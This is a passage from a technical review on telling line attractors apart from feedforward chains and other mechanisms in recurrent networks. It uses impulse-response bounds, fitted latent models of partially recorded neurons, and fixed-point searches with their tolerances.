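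Its $k$th Markov parameter, $d_k = CA^{k-1}B$, is the difference between the $k$th terms of the two impulse responses. By the Cayley-Hamilton theorem, every square matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation, so $A^n$ is a weighted sum of lower powers:

$$A^n = a_{n-1}A^{n-1} + \dots + a_1 A + a_0 I.$$

Multiplying by $CA^{k-1}$ on the left and by $B$ on the right gives

$$d_{k+n} = a_{n-1}\,d_{k+n-1} + \dots + a_1\,d_{k+1} + a_0\,d_k \qquad (k \ge 1).$$

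Each difference is therefore a fixed weighted sum of the $n$ differences before it. If the first $n$ are all zero, the next must be zero too, and so must every later one.

A one-unit integrator, $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$, has an impulse response that stays at 1 forever. A chain of $N$ stages whose links and output weights are all 1 has the same response for the first $N$ terms, then 0 after that. Together the two systems have $N+1$ state variables, so agreement on the first $N+1$ terms would guarantee that their responses are identical. They agree on only the first $N$, so the bound cannot be lowered.

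The characteristic equation for this pair is $A^{N+1} = A^N$, which gives $d_{k+N+1} = d_{k+N}$ for $k \ge 1$. Every difference from term $N+2$ onwards must equal the one before it, but the equation does not constrain term $N+1$.

The bound also implies that a linear network that copies a perfect integrator for exactly $N$ steps and then departs from it needs at least $N$ state variables, so none can do this with fewer units than the chain. In *Shift-Register Synthesis and BCH Decoding*, Massey proved the corresponding result for *shift registers*, circuits that compute each new number from a fixed count of previous ones.

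These results assume exact agreement. A single leaky unit with $w = 0.9999$ differs from the integrator at the second term, as the bound requires, but measurement errors of 1% would hide the difference for about 100 steps.

### Why a short record points to an integrator

Many mechanisms can explain any finite record of inputs and outputs. A chain of $K$ stages can reproduce the first $K$ terms of any impulse response if its output weights equal those terms, so data from a trial of $K$ steps cannot rule out a chain of that length.

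A natural response is to choose the network with the fewest state variables. The standard way to find their number is to arrange the impulse response in a *Hankel matrix*, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is term $i+j-1$. For a long enough record, the rank of this matrix equals the smallest number of state variables that can produce the response. For a chain of three stages, the first three terms and the first five terms give

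$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix has rank 1 and the second has rank 3. The smallest network that fits the three terms is a perfect one-unit integrator. No other network of that size fits, up to a rescaling of the unit, because the terms meet Tether's condition for a unique smallest solution. De Schutter warns that such a solution may not predict later terms, since the rank may rise with more data.

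So a preference for small models, though generally reasonable, makes a chain look like a line attractor whenever the record ends before activity reaches the end of the chain. *Minimal Order Recovery through Rank-adaptive Identification* (2025) avoids this error by assuming that the horizon exceeds the number of state variables.

### The same outputs from different coordinates

Let $S$ be any invertible matrix, and build a second network with

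$$\tilde A = SAS^{-1}, \qquad \tilde B = SB, \qquad \tilde C = CS^{-1}.$$

The transformed network, with $\tilde A = SAS^{-1}$, has Markov parameters $CS^{-1}(SAS^{-1})^{k-1}SB$. Every $S^{-1}S$ cancels, leaving $CA^{k-1}B$, so the two networks have the same impulse response. $A$ and $\tilde A$ also have the same eigenvalues, but $S$ can change the angles between the eigenvectors, and therefore how non-normal the network is.

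The amplifying pair from the section on non-normality shows how large the change can be. The pair is defined in continuous time, so the argument uses $e^{At}$ in place of $A^{k-1}$. All three networks below respond to a unit pulse with $40\,(e^{-t} - e^{-2t})$.

| Matrix of rates | Input weights | Output weights | Henrici's departure | Largest growth of any state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 40 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 40 | 10.0 |
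| $\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$ | $(0, 40)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | none |
| $\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$ | $(40, -40)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 0 | none |

The first network amplifies activity through its recurrent link. The second gets the factor of 40 from its input weight. The third is normal and has no such link; its output rises because two large, opposite contributions decay at different rates. Even unlimited input-output data cannot distinguish these networks, so such data cannot measure non-normality in a network's own units.

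The remaining ambiguity depends on whether the networks contain hidden parts. If two linear networks have no hidden parts and the same complete impulse response, exactly one matrix $S$ relates them, according to a theorem in De Schutter's survey. The proof in *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026) constructs $S$ by matching the state that a sequence of inputs produces in one network to the state it produces in the other.

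*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) introduced the state-space model S4, which relies on this freedom to choose convenient coordinates. A researcher asking how a particular network works doesn't have that choice, because the network's units already set the coordinates.

A complete impulse response limits the choice of coordinates in one way. Some $S$ makes a matrix normal if the matrix has a full set of eigenvectors, but a chain has only one eigenvector direction, so no $S$ can make it normal. Rescaling the stages can make the links arbitrarily weak, with larger output weights to compensate, but it can't make them zero.

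Even this limit disappears when the record is finite, because a larger normal network can imitate the chain. One example is a ring of 200 units with links of 1, where the input goes to the first unit and the output is the sum of the first 100 units.

| Network | Terms 1–100 | Terms 101–200 | Terms 201–300 | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-unit integrator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain of 100 stages | 1 | 0 | 0 | all 0 |
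| Ring of 200 units | 1 | 0 | 1 | 200 values, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 |

The ring is normal, and it matches the chain for 200 steps. During the first 100 steps all three networks are indistinguishable, although they have no eigenvalue in common except the value 1, which the ring shares with the integrator. (Only 101 of the ring's 200 eigenvector patterns affect the output. The bound for the ring and the chain is therefore $101 + 100 = 201$ terms, and they differ at exactly the 201st.)

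### What else would one need to know?

A limit on the number of state variables makes the finite-horizon proof usable. Suppose a linear network has 100 units and its first 101 Markov parameters are all exactly 1. It must then match a perfect integrator forever, which is possible only if $A$ has an eigenvalue of 1 whose pattern the input can reach and the output can read. A 100-unit chain could also produce the first 100 of these values, so the last one is needed to rule it out. The test doesn't show that the other eigenvalues are small, because patterns that the input can't reach or the output can't read could have large eigenvalues.

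When measurements are noisy, longer records help by reducing the error in the estimated Markov parameters, a benefit that the exact theorem does not show. Noise gives the Hankel matrix full rank, so one has to judge which of its singular values are too large to be noise. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), the standard method is reliable when the error in the estimated Markov parameters is smaller than the smallest nonzero singular value of the true Hankel matrix.

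A network that combines a perfect integrator and a slightly leaky unit can have the impulse response $\frac12(1 + 0.99^{k-1})$. Without measurement error, its Hankel matrix has rank 2. With 19 terms, which fill a 10-by-10 matrix, the second singular value is only 0.002. With 199 terms, which fill a 100-by-100 matrix, it is about 1.2. Independent errors of 0.01 in each term would contribute roughly 0.05 to the singular values of the smaller matrix and 0.25 to those of the larger one, so the second mode would be detectable only in the longer record.

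A 100-stage chain is much easier to detect once the record extends past the end of the chain's response. With 199 terms, all 100 singular values of its Hankel matrix are at least 0.5.

Internal noise can also reveal something about coordinates, provided one already knows how it enters the network. If independent noise of the same strength enters every unit of the three networks in the earlier table, the variance of the output is about 134 in the first, 0.58 in the second and 0.75 in the third. Their average responses are identical, but repeated trials would quickly distinguish the first network from the other two. Noise that arrives with the input would not help, because it has the same effect on the output of all three networks.

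The most direct remedy is to record the units themselves, which fixes the coordinates. (Recordings that cover only some of the units raise problems of their own, and setting the state by hand is a different kind of experiment. Later sections take up both.)

### Nonlinear networks

Most trained networks are nonlinear, and for them the simple bound fails. Consider an integrator with a ceiling:

$$x(t+1) = \min\big(x(t) + u(t),\; 1000\big).$$

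The network with a ceiling of 1,000 responds to a unit pulse with an output of 1 forever, just as the ordinary integrator does. Each network has one state variable, so if both were linear, agreement on two terms of the impulse response would prove that they give the same output for every input. These two agree on every term, but their outputs start to differ at step 1,001 if the input is 1 at every step. No trial, however long, will reveal the ceiling unless the inputs would take the running total above 1,000. A test of a nonlinear network therefore has to cover the range of inputs and totals as well as the length of time.

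No general formula can replace the linear bound. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recurrent networks, whether they give the same output on all input strings. The proof builds a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program and gives the same output as a second network until the program halts. An algorithm that could tell whether the two networks are equivalent could therefore tell whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in general. Nor can any algorithm calculate a sufficient test length from the weights of every pair, because testing all strings up to that length would then decide equivalence. The proof concerns worst-case networks with unlimited numerical precision, and a small trained integrator may be far easier to test.

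In another respect, nonlinearity makes the mechanism easier to identify. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, by Albertini and Sontag, studies continuous-time networks that start at rest and whose units all share one nonlinear activation function, such as the hyperbolic tangent. If two typical networks of this kind give the same output for every input, they have the same number of units and the same weights, except possibly for the order of the units and some changes of sign.

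A single unit with output $c\tanh(bu)$ shows why. If the unit were linear, only the product $cb$ would matter, so $b = 1$, $c = 1$ would be equivalent to $b = 0.5$, $c = 2$. With the nonlinearity, the two choices give nearly the same output at $u = 0.1$ (0.0997 and 0.0999) but different outputs at $u = 2$ (0.96 and 1.52). The input at which the response bends reveals the size of $b$, which fixes the unit's scale.

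Reordering units and flipping their signs leaves every measure of non-normality unchanged. If these are the only changes that preserve a network's input-output behavior, perfect input-output data would determine its non-normality, which such data cannot do for a linear network.

Real data fall well short of the exact agreement on all inputs that the theorem requires. Small inputs also barely engage the nonlinearity, so the two units above differ by only about 0.25% at $u = 0.1$. In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag show that equivalent discrete-time networks must also share the Markov parameters of their linear approximations at rest. If the inputs are so small that only these parameters can be measured, the data again cannot distinguish networks whose linear approximations differ only by a change of coordinates.

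The word "typical" also excludes cases that matter here. The discrete-time theorem requires the input to reach every unit directly, with a weight of different magnitude for each unit. A literal chain does not meet this condition because its input enters only the first stage.

The theorems also do not cover *rectified linear units*, which output zero for negative input and leave positive input unchanged. Multiplying all of such a unit's incoming weights by 40 and dividing its outgoing weights by 40 does not change the network's output for any input. The first two networks in the table of coordinates differ by this change, so with rectified units they would remain indistinguishable, although one amplifies activity tenfold and the other does not amplify it.

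## Can a model fitted to recorded activity reveal the mechanism?

Recording a circuit's units fixes its coordinates, which inputs and outputs alone cannot do for a linear network. But experimenters can usually record only a small fraction of an animal's neurons, so many neuroscientists fit a model to the recorded activity and analyse the model instead of the circuit. If the model has one activity pattern that decays very slowly, they may conclude that the circuit has a line attractor.

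### A line attractor for aggression

Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, drew this conclusion about a part of the mouse hypothalamus where stimulation triggers attacks. They recorded from male mice that met an intruder in their home cage, using calcium imaging, which tracks neurons' activity through a fluorescent signal. Each recording covered roughly a hundred neurons or slightly more.

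Their model is a form of *latent linear dynamical system*. A few hidden variables $x$ follow a linear rule, and each recorded neuron's activity $y$ is a weighted sum of them plus noise:

$$x(t) = A\,x(t-1) + V u(t) + b, \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + d + \text{noise}.$$

Nair and colleagues used a version that switches between three or four such rules during a recording. For each mouse, they chose the smallest model that captured 90% of the variance in activity, which had seven or eight hidden variables. The input $u$ consisted of the distance between the mice and the angle at which the resident faced the intruder.

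The eigenvalues of $A$ give the model's time constants. To decide whether one of them stands out, Nair and colleagues defined the *line attractor score*,

$$\log_2 \frac{\tau_1}{\tau_2},$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the longest and second-longest time constants. Eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.5, for example, have time constants of 99.5 and 1.4 steps and a score of 6.1. The methods section of the paper expects a score above 1 for a line attractor, but the results count any score above 0. Only the stricter threshold is informative, because the score can never be negative.

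The score depends only on the ratio of two time constants, so time constants of 2 and 1 milliseconds reach the threshold of 1 even though both are short. The score also barely distinguishes slow growth from slow decay, because eigenvalues of 1.01 and 0.99 have almost the same nominal time constant.

In the rule that was active during most attacks, one pattern had a time constant of over 100 seconds. Activity along this pattern was low while the mouse sniffed the intruder, higher while it mounted him to assert dominance, and highest while it attacked.

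### The same result from a chain

Qian and colleagues tested this kind of inference on simulated circuits whose mechanism they knew. They built an approximate line attractor and a functionally feedforward chain, each with 500 neurons, and gave both an input to integrate. They then fitted a latent linear dynamical system with five hidden variables to the activity of 25 neurons (5%) from each network. They also gave the fitting procedure the exact input.

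Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well. The table gives time constants in units of a single neuron's own time constant.

| | Line attractor | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Longest true time constant | 1,000 | 1 |
| Second-longest true time constant | 1.25 | 1 |
| True score | 9.6 | 0 |
| Score of the fitted model | above 6 | above 6 |

The model fitted to the line attractor's activity underestimated the network's longest time constant but had the right structure. The model fitted to the chain's activity had a slow line that the chain itself lacks.

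Two features of the test made the chain especially hard to recognize. During the 50 time constants simulated, activity traveled through only about a tenth of the stages, so it never ran out of stages. The chain also had direct connections from every stage to the last one, which concentrated most of its activity in a few dimensions. A chain without these connections spreads its activity over more dimensions, and a model with five hidden variables might have fitted it visibly worse.

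Qian and colleagues' explanation applies more widely. A model with five variables and the same single-neuron time constant has too few stages for a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only with an eigenvalue near 1.

### Why unseen neurons look like feedback

To study the error mathematically, Qian and colleagues replaced the task with independent noise delivered to every neuron of a linear "teacher" network. A smaller "student" network has one unit for each observed neuron. They chose the student's weights to best predict each moment's change in activity from the current activity. With an unlimited recording of every neuron, this method recovers the teacher's weights exactly.

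The case of one observed neuron shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let $x$ be its activity and $h$ the input it receives from the rest of the network:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + h + \text{noise}.$$

Scale the noise so that an isolated neuron has variance 1, and let $V$ be the actual variance of $x$. In the steady state, decay removes variance at the rate $2V$, while the noise supplies 2 and the network supplies $2\,\text{Cov}(h,x)$. These must balance, so $\text{Cov}(h,x) = V - 1$. The student has no access to $h$ and approximates it by feedback $\hat a x$. The best value of $\hat a$ is

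$$\hat a = \frac{\text{Cov}(h,x)}{V} = 1 - \frac{1}{V}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{1-\hat a} = V.$$

The fitted time constant equals the neuron's variance, so the neuron looks slower whenever its activity is more variable than an isolated neuron's.

Partial observation does limited harm in a normal network, because $V$ is a weighted average of the time constants of the network's patterns and so cannot exceed the longest of them. Qian and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of observed neurons, the real parts of the student's eigenvalues stay within the range of the teacher's. Partial observation therefore cannot create a time constant longer than any in the normal network, though it can change the gaps between time constants.

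A symmetric line attractor survives even heavy subsampling. Suppose it has 500 neurons, one time constant of 1,000 and the rest 1.25, and that its slow pattern is spread evenly over the neurons. If 25 neurons are visible, the student's longest time constant is

$$0.05 \times 1000 + 0.95 \times 1.25 \approx 51,$$

and the others are 1.25. The score falls from 9.6 to 5.4, which is still far above the threshold.

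In a chain, the noise that enters at each stage travels on to all later ones and raises their variance. At the last of $N$ stages the variance is

$$V = 1 + \frac12 + \frac38 + \frac5{16} + \dots \approx 2\sqrt{N/\pi},$$

with one term for each stage. An observer who records only the last stage obtains the following values, although every real time constant is 1 and no stage has any feedback.

| Stages in the chain | Fitted feedback | Fitted time constant |
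|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11.3 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.991 | 113 |

If the observer records several stages at the end of the chain, the student reproduces the links between them. It makes up for the missing earlier stages with feedback on the first stage it can see. For three observed stages and a very long chain, Qian and colleagues' result approaches

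$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

in which the first observed stage sustains itself and drives the next. The eigenvalues are 1, 0 and 0, as in a line attractor. In practice several of the others come out well above 0, because the eigenvalues of a chain are so sensitive to small errors.

### Does a different network or method avoid the error?

Even two neurons can produce a fitted time constant that is far too long. If the second neuron drives the first with weight 10 and there are no other connections, both eigenvalues of the weight matrix are 0 and both time constants are 1. The covariance $c$ of their activities decays at the rate $2c$ and grows at the rate 10 through the link, so it settles at $c = 5$. The first neuron's variance is then $1 + 10 \times 5 = 51$. If only this neuron is recorded, its fitted time constant is 51. With a link of weight 1,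 it would be 1.5, so the error is serious only when amplification is strong.

Qian and colleagues found the same effect in large low-rank networks, which are often used to model the cortex. The networks had 500 neurons, strong links between orthogonal patterns and eigenvalues of 0. When they fitted a model to the activity of 5% of the neurons, a rank-two network appeared to have a line attractor and a rank-three network a plane attractor. For strong links and unlimited data, their theory predicts one more slow direction in each case. They attribute the difference to the finite length of the recordings.

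In the two-neuron example, comparing the model with the data over a longer interval would reveal the mistake. The correlation between the first neuron's activity and its activity five time constants later is 0.04, whereas the fitted model predicts 0.91. Checking predictions only a moment ahead would miss this difference. Such a free-running comparison helps only if the recording lasts longer than the real memory, which it did not in the test with the 500-stage chain.

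Nonlinear networks can produce more dramatic errors. In a linear model, an eigenvalue above 1 would make activity grow without limit, which the data rule out. If the units saturate, the activity stays bounded and can settle into a cycle or a new fixed point instead. Qian and colleagues simulated a saturating low-rank network that settles back to rest, and fitted 5% or 10% of its neurons with four methods:

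- *maximum a posteriori estimation*, the regression described above with a mild penalty on large weights
- *CORNN*, which turns the fit into a convex optimization problem
- *backpropagation through time*, the usual way to train a recurrent network
- *FORCE*, which corrects the weights continually while the network runs

All four produced the wrong attractor structure, including limit cycles absent from the original network. In a related test with an unstructured non-normal network, adding 200 hidden units to a student trained by backpropagation did not solve the problem. Hidden units make a better solution possible, but the recorded activity does not guarantee that training will find it. Qian and colleagues describe their simulations as proofs of concept, so the results do not show how often published fits are wrong.

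They also tried *delay embeddings*, which avoid fitting equations. The method combines each observation with several earlier ones, in the hope that the history of the visible neurons can substitute for the activity of the hidden ones. They used 5, 10 or 20 delays at three spacings and plotted the two main components for the line attractor and the chain. The plots did not appear to distinguish the two mechanisms. The longest history covered only about 4 of the simulation's 50 time constants, and they leave a fuller study of the method to future work.

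### What the hypothalamus fit can support

There is good evidence that the recorded hypothalamic population carries a slow, graded signal that rises as an encounter escalates. Nair and colleagues found this signal in every mouse they analysed in detail, and it remained when they left the tracking data out of the model. About 20% of the neurons contributed to it, and some visibly ramped up and stayed active. They found no slow pattern when they applied the same analysis to another hypothalamic region, the medial preoptic area, so the method does not yield a line attractor in every region.

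That contrast doesn't show what produces the slow signal. The chain in Qian and colleagues' test was mistaken for a line attractor because its activity was slow, but activity in the preoptic area was fast.

A literal chain seems unlikely here, since cells with time constants of 100 milliseconds would need about 1,000 stages to hold a signal for 100 seconds. A line attractor made of the same cells would need feedback within 0.1% of the exact value, which is also hard to achieve. Slow chemical signals such as neuropeptides, which Nair and colleagues mention as a possibility, would relax both requirements. Slow input from neurons outside the recording would make both mechanisms unnecessary.

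Nair and colleagues had one piece of evidence beyond the fit. In some sessions they removed the intruder and introduced another male 30 to 60 seconds later. The activity moved away from the slow line and then returned to almost the same point on it, as a line attractor predicts. But a new intruder is a sensory event, and a slow outside input could have lasted through the exchange and restored the activity.

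Among 14 mice, those with longer fitted time constants spent more time attacking ($r^2 = 0.77$). This correlation might reflect a difference in the circuit, or it might arise because longer fights supply longer-lasting input, which would appear as slow dynamics in the fitted model.

The fit supports a compact description of the activity and makes a line attractor worth testing. Nair and colleagues state that a definitive test requires perturbing the neurons, which Vinograd, Nair and colleagues later did in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024).

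### When a model replaces input with memory

Unrecorded input can make a fitted model wrong even if every neuron is recorded. For example, a leaky unit with feedback 0.5 and a constant input of 1 settles at 2, because $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$. A model without the input fits this steady activity perfectly with feedback of 1, as though the unit were storing the value. Adding the input to the model is not enough to correct it, since feedback of 1 and an input weight of 0 still fit. The data can distinguish the two explanations only if the input varies.

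Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, found a similar problem in a simulated larval zebrafish. The simulated fish responds to moving patterns through a known circuit. They modelled 36 of its units, all fully observed. Direction signals from the eyes pass through an early and a late stage of a region called the pretectum, then to units that control swimming. The late stage has no recurrent connections.

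They first used the true circuit, without visual input, to predict activity from its own past. Its predictions were worse than assuming that activity would stay at its recent average. Without input, the circuit's activity decays to rest, but the recorded activity continued because the fish was still watching the pattern. Ranking models by prediction error would therefore have favoured the recent-average prediction over the correct mechanism. When the circuit received the visual input, its error fell to the limit of numerical precision.

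Lueckmann and colleagues then searched for new models that included the visual input. A large language model wrote and revised the code of candidate models, and the search favoured those with the lowest prediction error. On new data from the three visual conditions used in training, the best model had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods. It did much worse on a fourth condition that was absent from the training data.

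Its Jacobian showed why. The model largely lacked the real connections from the early to the late pretectum and instead had strong recurrent connections within the late stage, so it used memory in place of sensory input.

In a second search, Lueckmann and colleagues supplied the circuit's wiring diagram, which specified the connections that exist but not their strengths or signs. The best resulting model recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition between the two stages. Its error was more than 30 times smaller than the unconstrained model's for effective connectivity, and more than 5 times smaller for responses to a brief disturbance. It also predicted the unfamiliar condition much better.

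The wiring diagram ruled out recurrence in the late stage, so the search did not contribute to that part of the repair. The search did have to find the signs and strengths of the connections, so their recovery is stronger evidence. The approach suits circuits with few connections. It would help much less with a functionally feedforward network in which every neuron connects to every other, because the wiring diagram would exclude no connections. Lueckmann and colleagues leave partly observed circuits to future work.

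### When every unit is visible

Most of these difficulties disappear in an artificial network. A researcher can read every unit's activity without measurement noise, knows each unit's equation and all its inputs, and can rerun the network on new inputs. The researcher can also read the weights directly instead of estimating them from activity.

The same difficulties arise if the researcher reduces the activity to a few dimensions and analyses only the dynamics of those dimensions, because the omitted patterns have the same effect as unrecorded neurons. Qian and colleagues fitted small latent models to the activity of all 500 neurons in their chain. They note that the usual rule of choosing the smallest model that explains enough variance would select at most two dimensions and again lead to a false line attractor.

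The summed activity of a plain discrete-time chain of 100 stages matches the output of a perfect integrator for the first 100 steps, so a one-dimensional model fitted to that sum would have an eigenvalue of 1.

Even a reduction that preserves nearly all the variance can mislead. In the noisy two-neuron network with a link of 10, the first principal component points along $(0.995, 0.099)$ and captures 99% of the variance. A researcher who keeps it and discards the other component will find feedback of 0.98 and a time constant of 51. Using the true weights does not help, as rewriting the weight matrix in terms of the two components shows:

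$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 9.90 \\ -0.10 & -0.98 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The upper left entry is the main component's feedback on itself. In the full network, a loop through the small component cancels this feedback. The main component weakly inhibits the small one, which drives the main one with a strength of 9.90. Discarding 1% of the variance removes the loop and leaves what looks like an approximate line attractor.

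The upper right entry measures how strongly the discarded activity drives the activity that remains, so it is a useful check on any such reduction. A researcher with access to all the weights can calculate it. If it is close to zero, the remaining dimensions follow their own dynamics and their eigenvalues are eigenvalues of the full network. If it is large, a pattern with very little variance may be controlling the rest. In a nonlinear network, the entry comes from the Jacobian and changes with the state, so the check has to cover the states the network visits during the task.

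## What do fixed points and linearization reveal, and what do they miss?

A researcher with all of a network's weights can calculate its Jacobian at any state, but each Jacobian describes only the dynamics near that state. Researchers usually calculate it at fixed points. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, set out a procedure for finding these points that many later studies follow.

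### How the search works

For a network with the update rule $h(t+1) = F(h(t), u)$, define

$$q(h) = \tfrac12\,|F(h,u) - h|^2.$$

This is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. In continuous time, the rate of change $dh/dt$ takes the place of $F(h,u) - h$. The search then has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on typical inputs and pick states at random from its trajectories.
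2. Hold the input constant, usually at zero, and use a numerical optimizer to reduce $q$ from each of these states.
3. Keep the resulting states whose $q$ is below a chosen tolerance, and merge those that nearly coincide.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining state.
5. Find its eigenvalues. In discrete time, a size near 1 marks a pattern that persists.

Running the network until it settles would find only stable fixed points. Reducing $q$ also finds *saddles*, which attract the state in some directions and repel it in others. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits and found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. A saddle explains how the network switches from one memory to another. When they gradually strengthened an input pulse that flips one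 bit, the state came closer to a saddle and, once the pulse was strong enough, crossed to the new memory.

A 100-unit network trained to report the average of its last two inputs has to hold two graded values. A search for slow points in this network found a plane of them. At each point, two activity patterns had eigenvalues near zero (in continuous time, a pattern with an eigenvalue of zero persists), and the other 98 patterns decayed quickly.

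To test whether these Jacobians captured the computation, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with 2,000 linear systems, one per slow point, and always used the one closest to the current state. When a new input between −1 and 1 arrived, the linear version stored it with a typical error of 0.08, but moved the previous input to its new place with a typical error of 0.27.

### Which input, and which starting states?

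A fixed point is defined only for a particular constant input. With zero input, every state of a perfect one-unit integrator is a fixed point. A constant input of 0.1 moves the state by 0.1 at every step, so $q$ is 0.005 everywhere and there are no fixed points. A search for a line attractor should therefore switch off the inputs that the network sums, but leave on any signal, such as a task cue, that stays on while the network holds the sum.

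*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* describes how the fixed points of a network trained on context-dependent decisions change with its sensory input. With the input off, a stable fixed point with one slow direction governs the states near the start of a trial. With the input on, an unstable fixed point separates two stable ones, one for each choice.

If the input keeps changing, the fixed point moves. Hannagan recomputed the fixed point at every step of a Continuous Thought Machine and found that the network's state followed it almost exactly one step behind. The fixed points therefore reveal a lot about the trajectory, although the network never rests at any of them. Every fixed point of an untrained version was also attracting, so the attraction is not evidence of learning.

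The search can also miss fixed points far from its starting states. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) reports 10,000 starting states, whereas *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six for each of two rhythms, all close to that rhythm's average activity. Six may be enough to find a fixed point inside a known oscillation, but they provide little information about the rest of the state space.

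Networks of rectified linear units allow an exact search for fixed points. Once one specifies which units are active, the network is linear, so one can solve for its fixed point and check that the solution activates the same units. A network of 100 units has $2^{100}$ combinations of active units to check, but only some of them can occur if its recurrent weights have low rank. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) uses this to find all 17 fixed points of one network. An approximate search that solved the same number of equations usually missed some of them.

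*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) builds on a faster exact method that finds cycles as well as fixed points. It adds an algorithm that traces the curves and surfaces along which states approach or leave these points.

An exhaustive search can find fixed points that have nothing to do with the task. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to keep only the fixed points within a set distance of states the network visited.

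### How slow is slow enough?

The choice of tolerance determines what counts as a fixed point. Take the ghost from the earlier section, $dx/dt = \mu + x^2$ with $\mu = 10^{-4}$. It has no fixed point, but at $x = 0$

$$q = \tfrac12\,(10^{-4})^2 = 5 \times 10^{-9}.$$

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) uses a tolerance of $10^{-8}$. At that tolerance, this state and every other state between $-0.0064$ and $0.0064$ would count as approximate fixed points. Plotted together, they would look like a short line attractor with eigenvalues close to zero.

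Published tolerances vary by many orders of magnitude. *JEDI* (2026) reports $10^{-15}$ for a network trained on a memory task and $10^{-9}$ for a model of motor cortex recordings. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* (2023) reports $7 \times 10^{-3}$, though the rejected candidates had much larger $q$ than the accepted ones.

These numbers are hard to compare because $q$ depends on how it is normalized and on the time step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues divided the squared distance by the number of units instead of by 2, which makes $q$ 50 times smaller in a 100-unit network. Simulating the ghost in steps of 0.1 time units moves the state a tenth as far per step, so $q$ falls to $5 \times 10^{-11}$ even though the dynamics are the same.

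A better way to choose the tolerance is to start from the horizon. Suppose the state may drift by at most $\delta$ in $T$ steps. Its speed must then stay below $\delta/T$, which means

$$q < \tfrac12\left(\frac{\delta}{T}\right)^2.$$

For a drift of 0.1 in 200 steps, the limit is $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$. But the state can speed up after it leaves the point, so one should also run the network from the accepted states and measure the drift directly. Sussillo and Barak ran their averaging network from its slow points for 1,000 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for a typical trial. The long runs showed that two fixed points organized a slow movement across the plane, which hardly mattered within a trial.

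Repeating the search at several tolerances gives more information. The table compares three systems from the section on slow points: the exact line attractor that stores $d$ between $-1$ and 1, the altered version in which $d$ drifts at $-0.003\,d$, and the ghost.

| Tolerance on $q$ | Exact line attractor | Altered line | Ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | whole line | whole line | $\lvert x\rvert < 0.066$ |
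| $10^{-6}$ | whole line | $\lvert d\rvert < 0.67$ | $\lvert x\rvert < 0.036$ |
| $10^{-8}$ | whole line | $\lvert d\rvert < 0.067$ | $\lvert x\rvert < 0.0064$ |
| $10^{-10}$ | whole line | $\lvert d\rvert < 0.0067$ | none |

All three look like lines with a loose tolerance. A strict tolerance leaves only the altered line's single true fixed point, so a researcher who used only that tolerance would miss the slow line that stores the value during a trial.

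Results at the strict end of the sweep are harder to interpret because $q$ is so flat along a line or plane attractor that the optimizer may stop early. Sussillo and Barak acknowledge that their two fixed points, with $q$ around $10^{-21}$, might be ghosts rather than true fixed points. *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) also concludes that a numerical search needs analytical help to distinguish slow points from fixed points.

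### Can one linearize around a slow point?

Near a fixed point, the Jacobian term accounts for most of the motion. A slow point also has a small nonzero velocity, so Sussillo and Barak require the Jacobian term to exceed both this velocity and the curvature term that linearization ignores. Both conditions can hold in a ring-shaped region around the point, but not at the point itself.

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* takes a stricter view and rejects linear approximations around slow points. The ghost example suggests that whether such an approximation works depends on direction and duration. At the ghost's centre the Jacobian is zero, so no displacement along the slow direction can satisfy the two conditions. Keeping the leftover velocity gives the approximation $dx/dt = \mu$. Starting from zero, this predicts $x = 0.005$ after 50 time units, 0.010 after 100 and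 0.015 after 150. The true values are 0.0055, 0.016 and 0.14, so the approximation is adequate for a short trial but not near the escape.

Directions across the slow path are less of a problem. Sussillo and Barak give a two-variable ghost whose Jacobian at the slowest point is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The linearization has eigenvalues of 0 along the path and $-2$ across it, though the paper prints $-\sqrt2$ for the second. It correctly describes the quick return to the path but cannot describe the escape.

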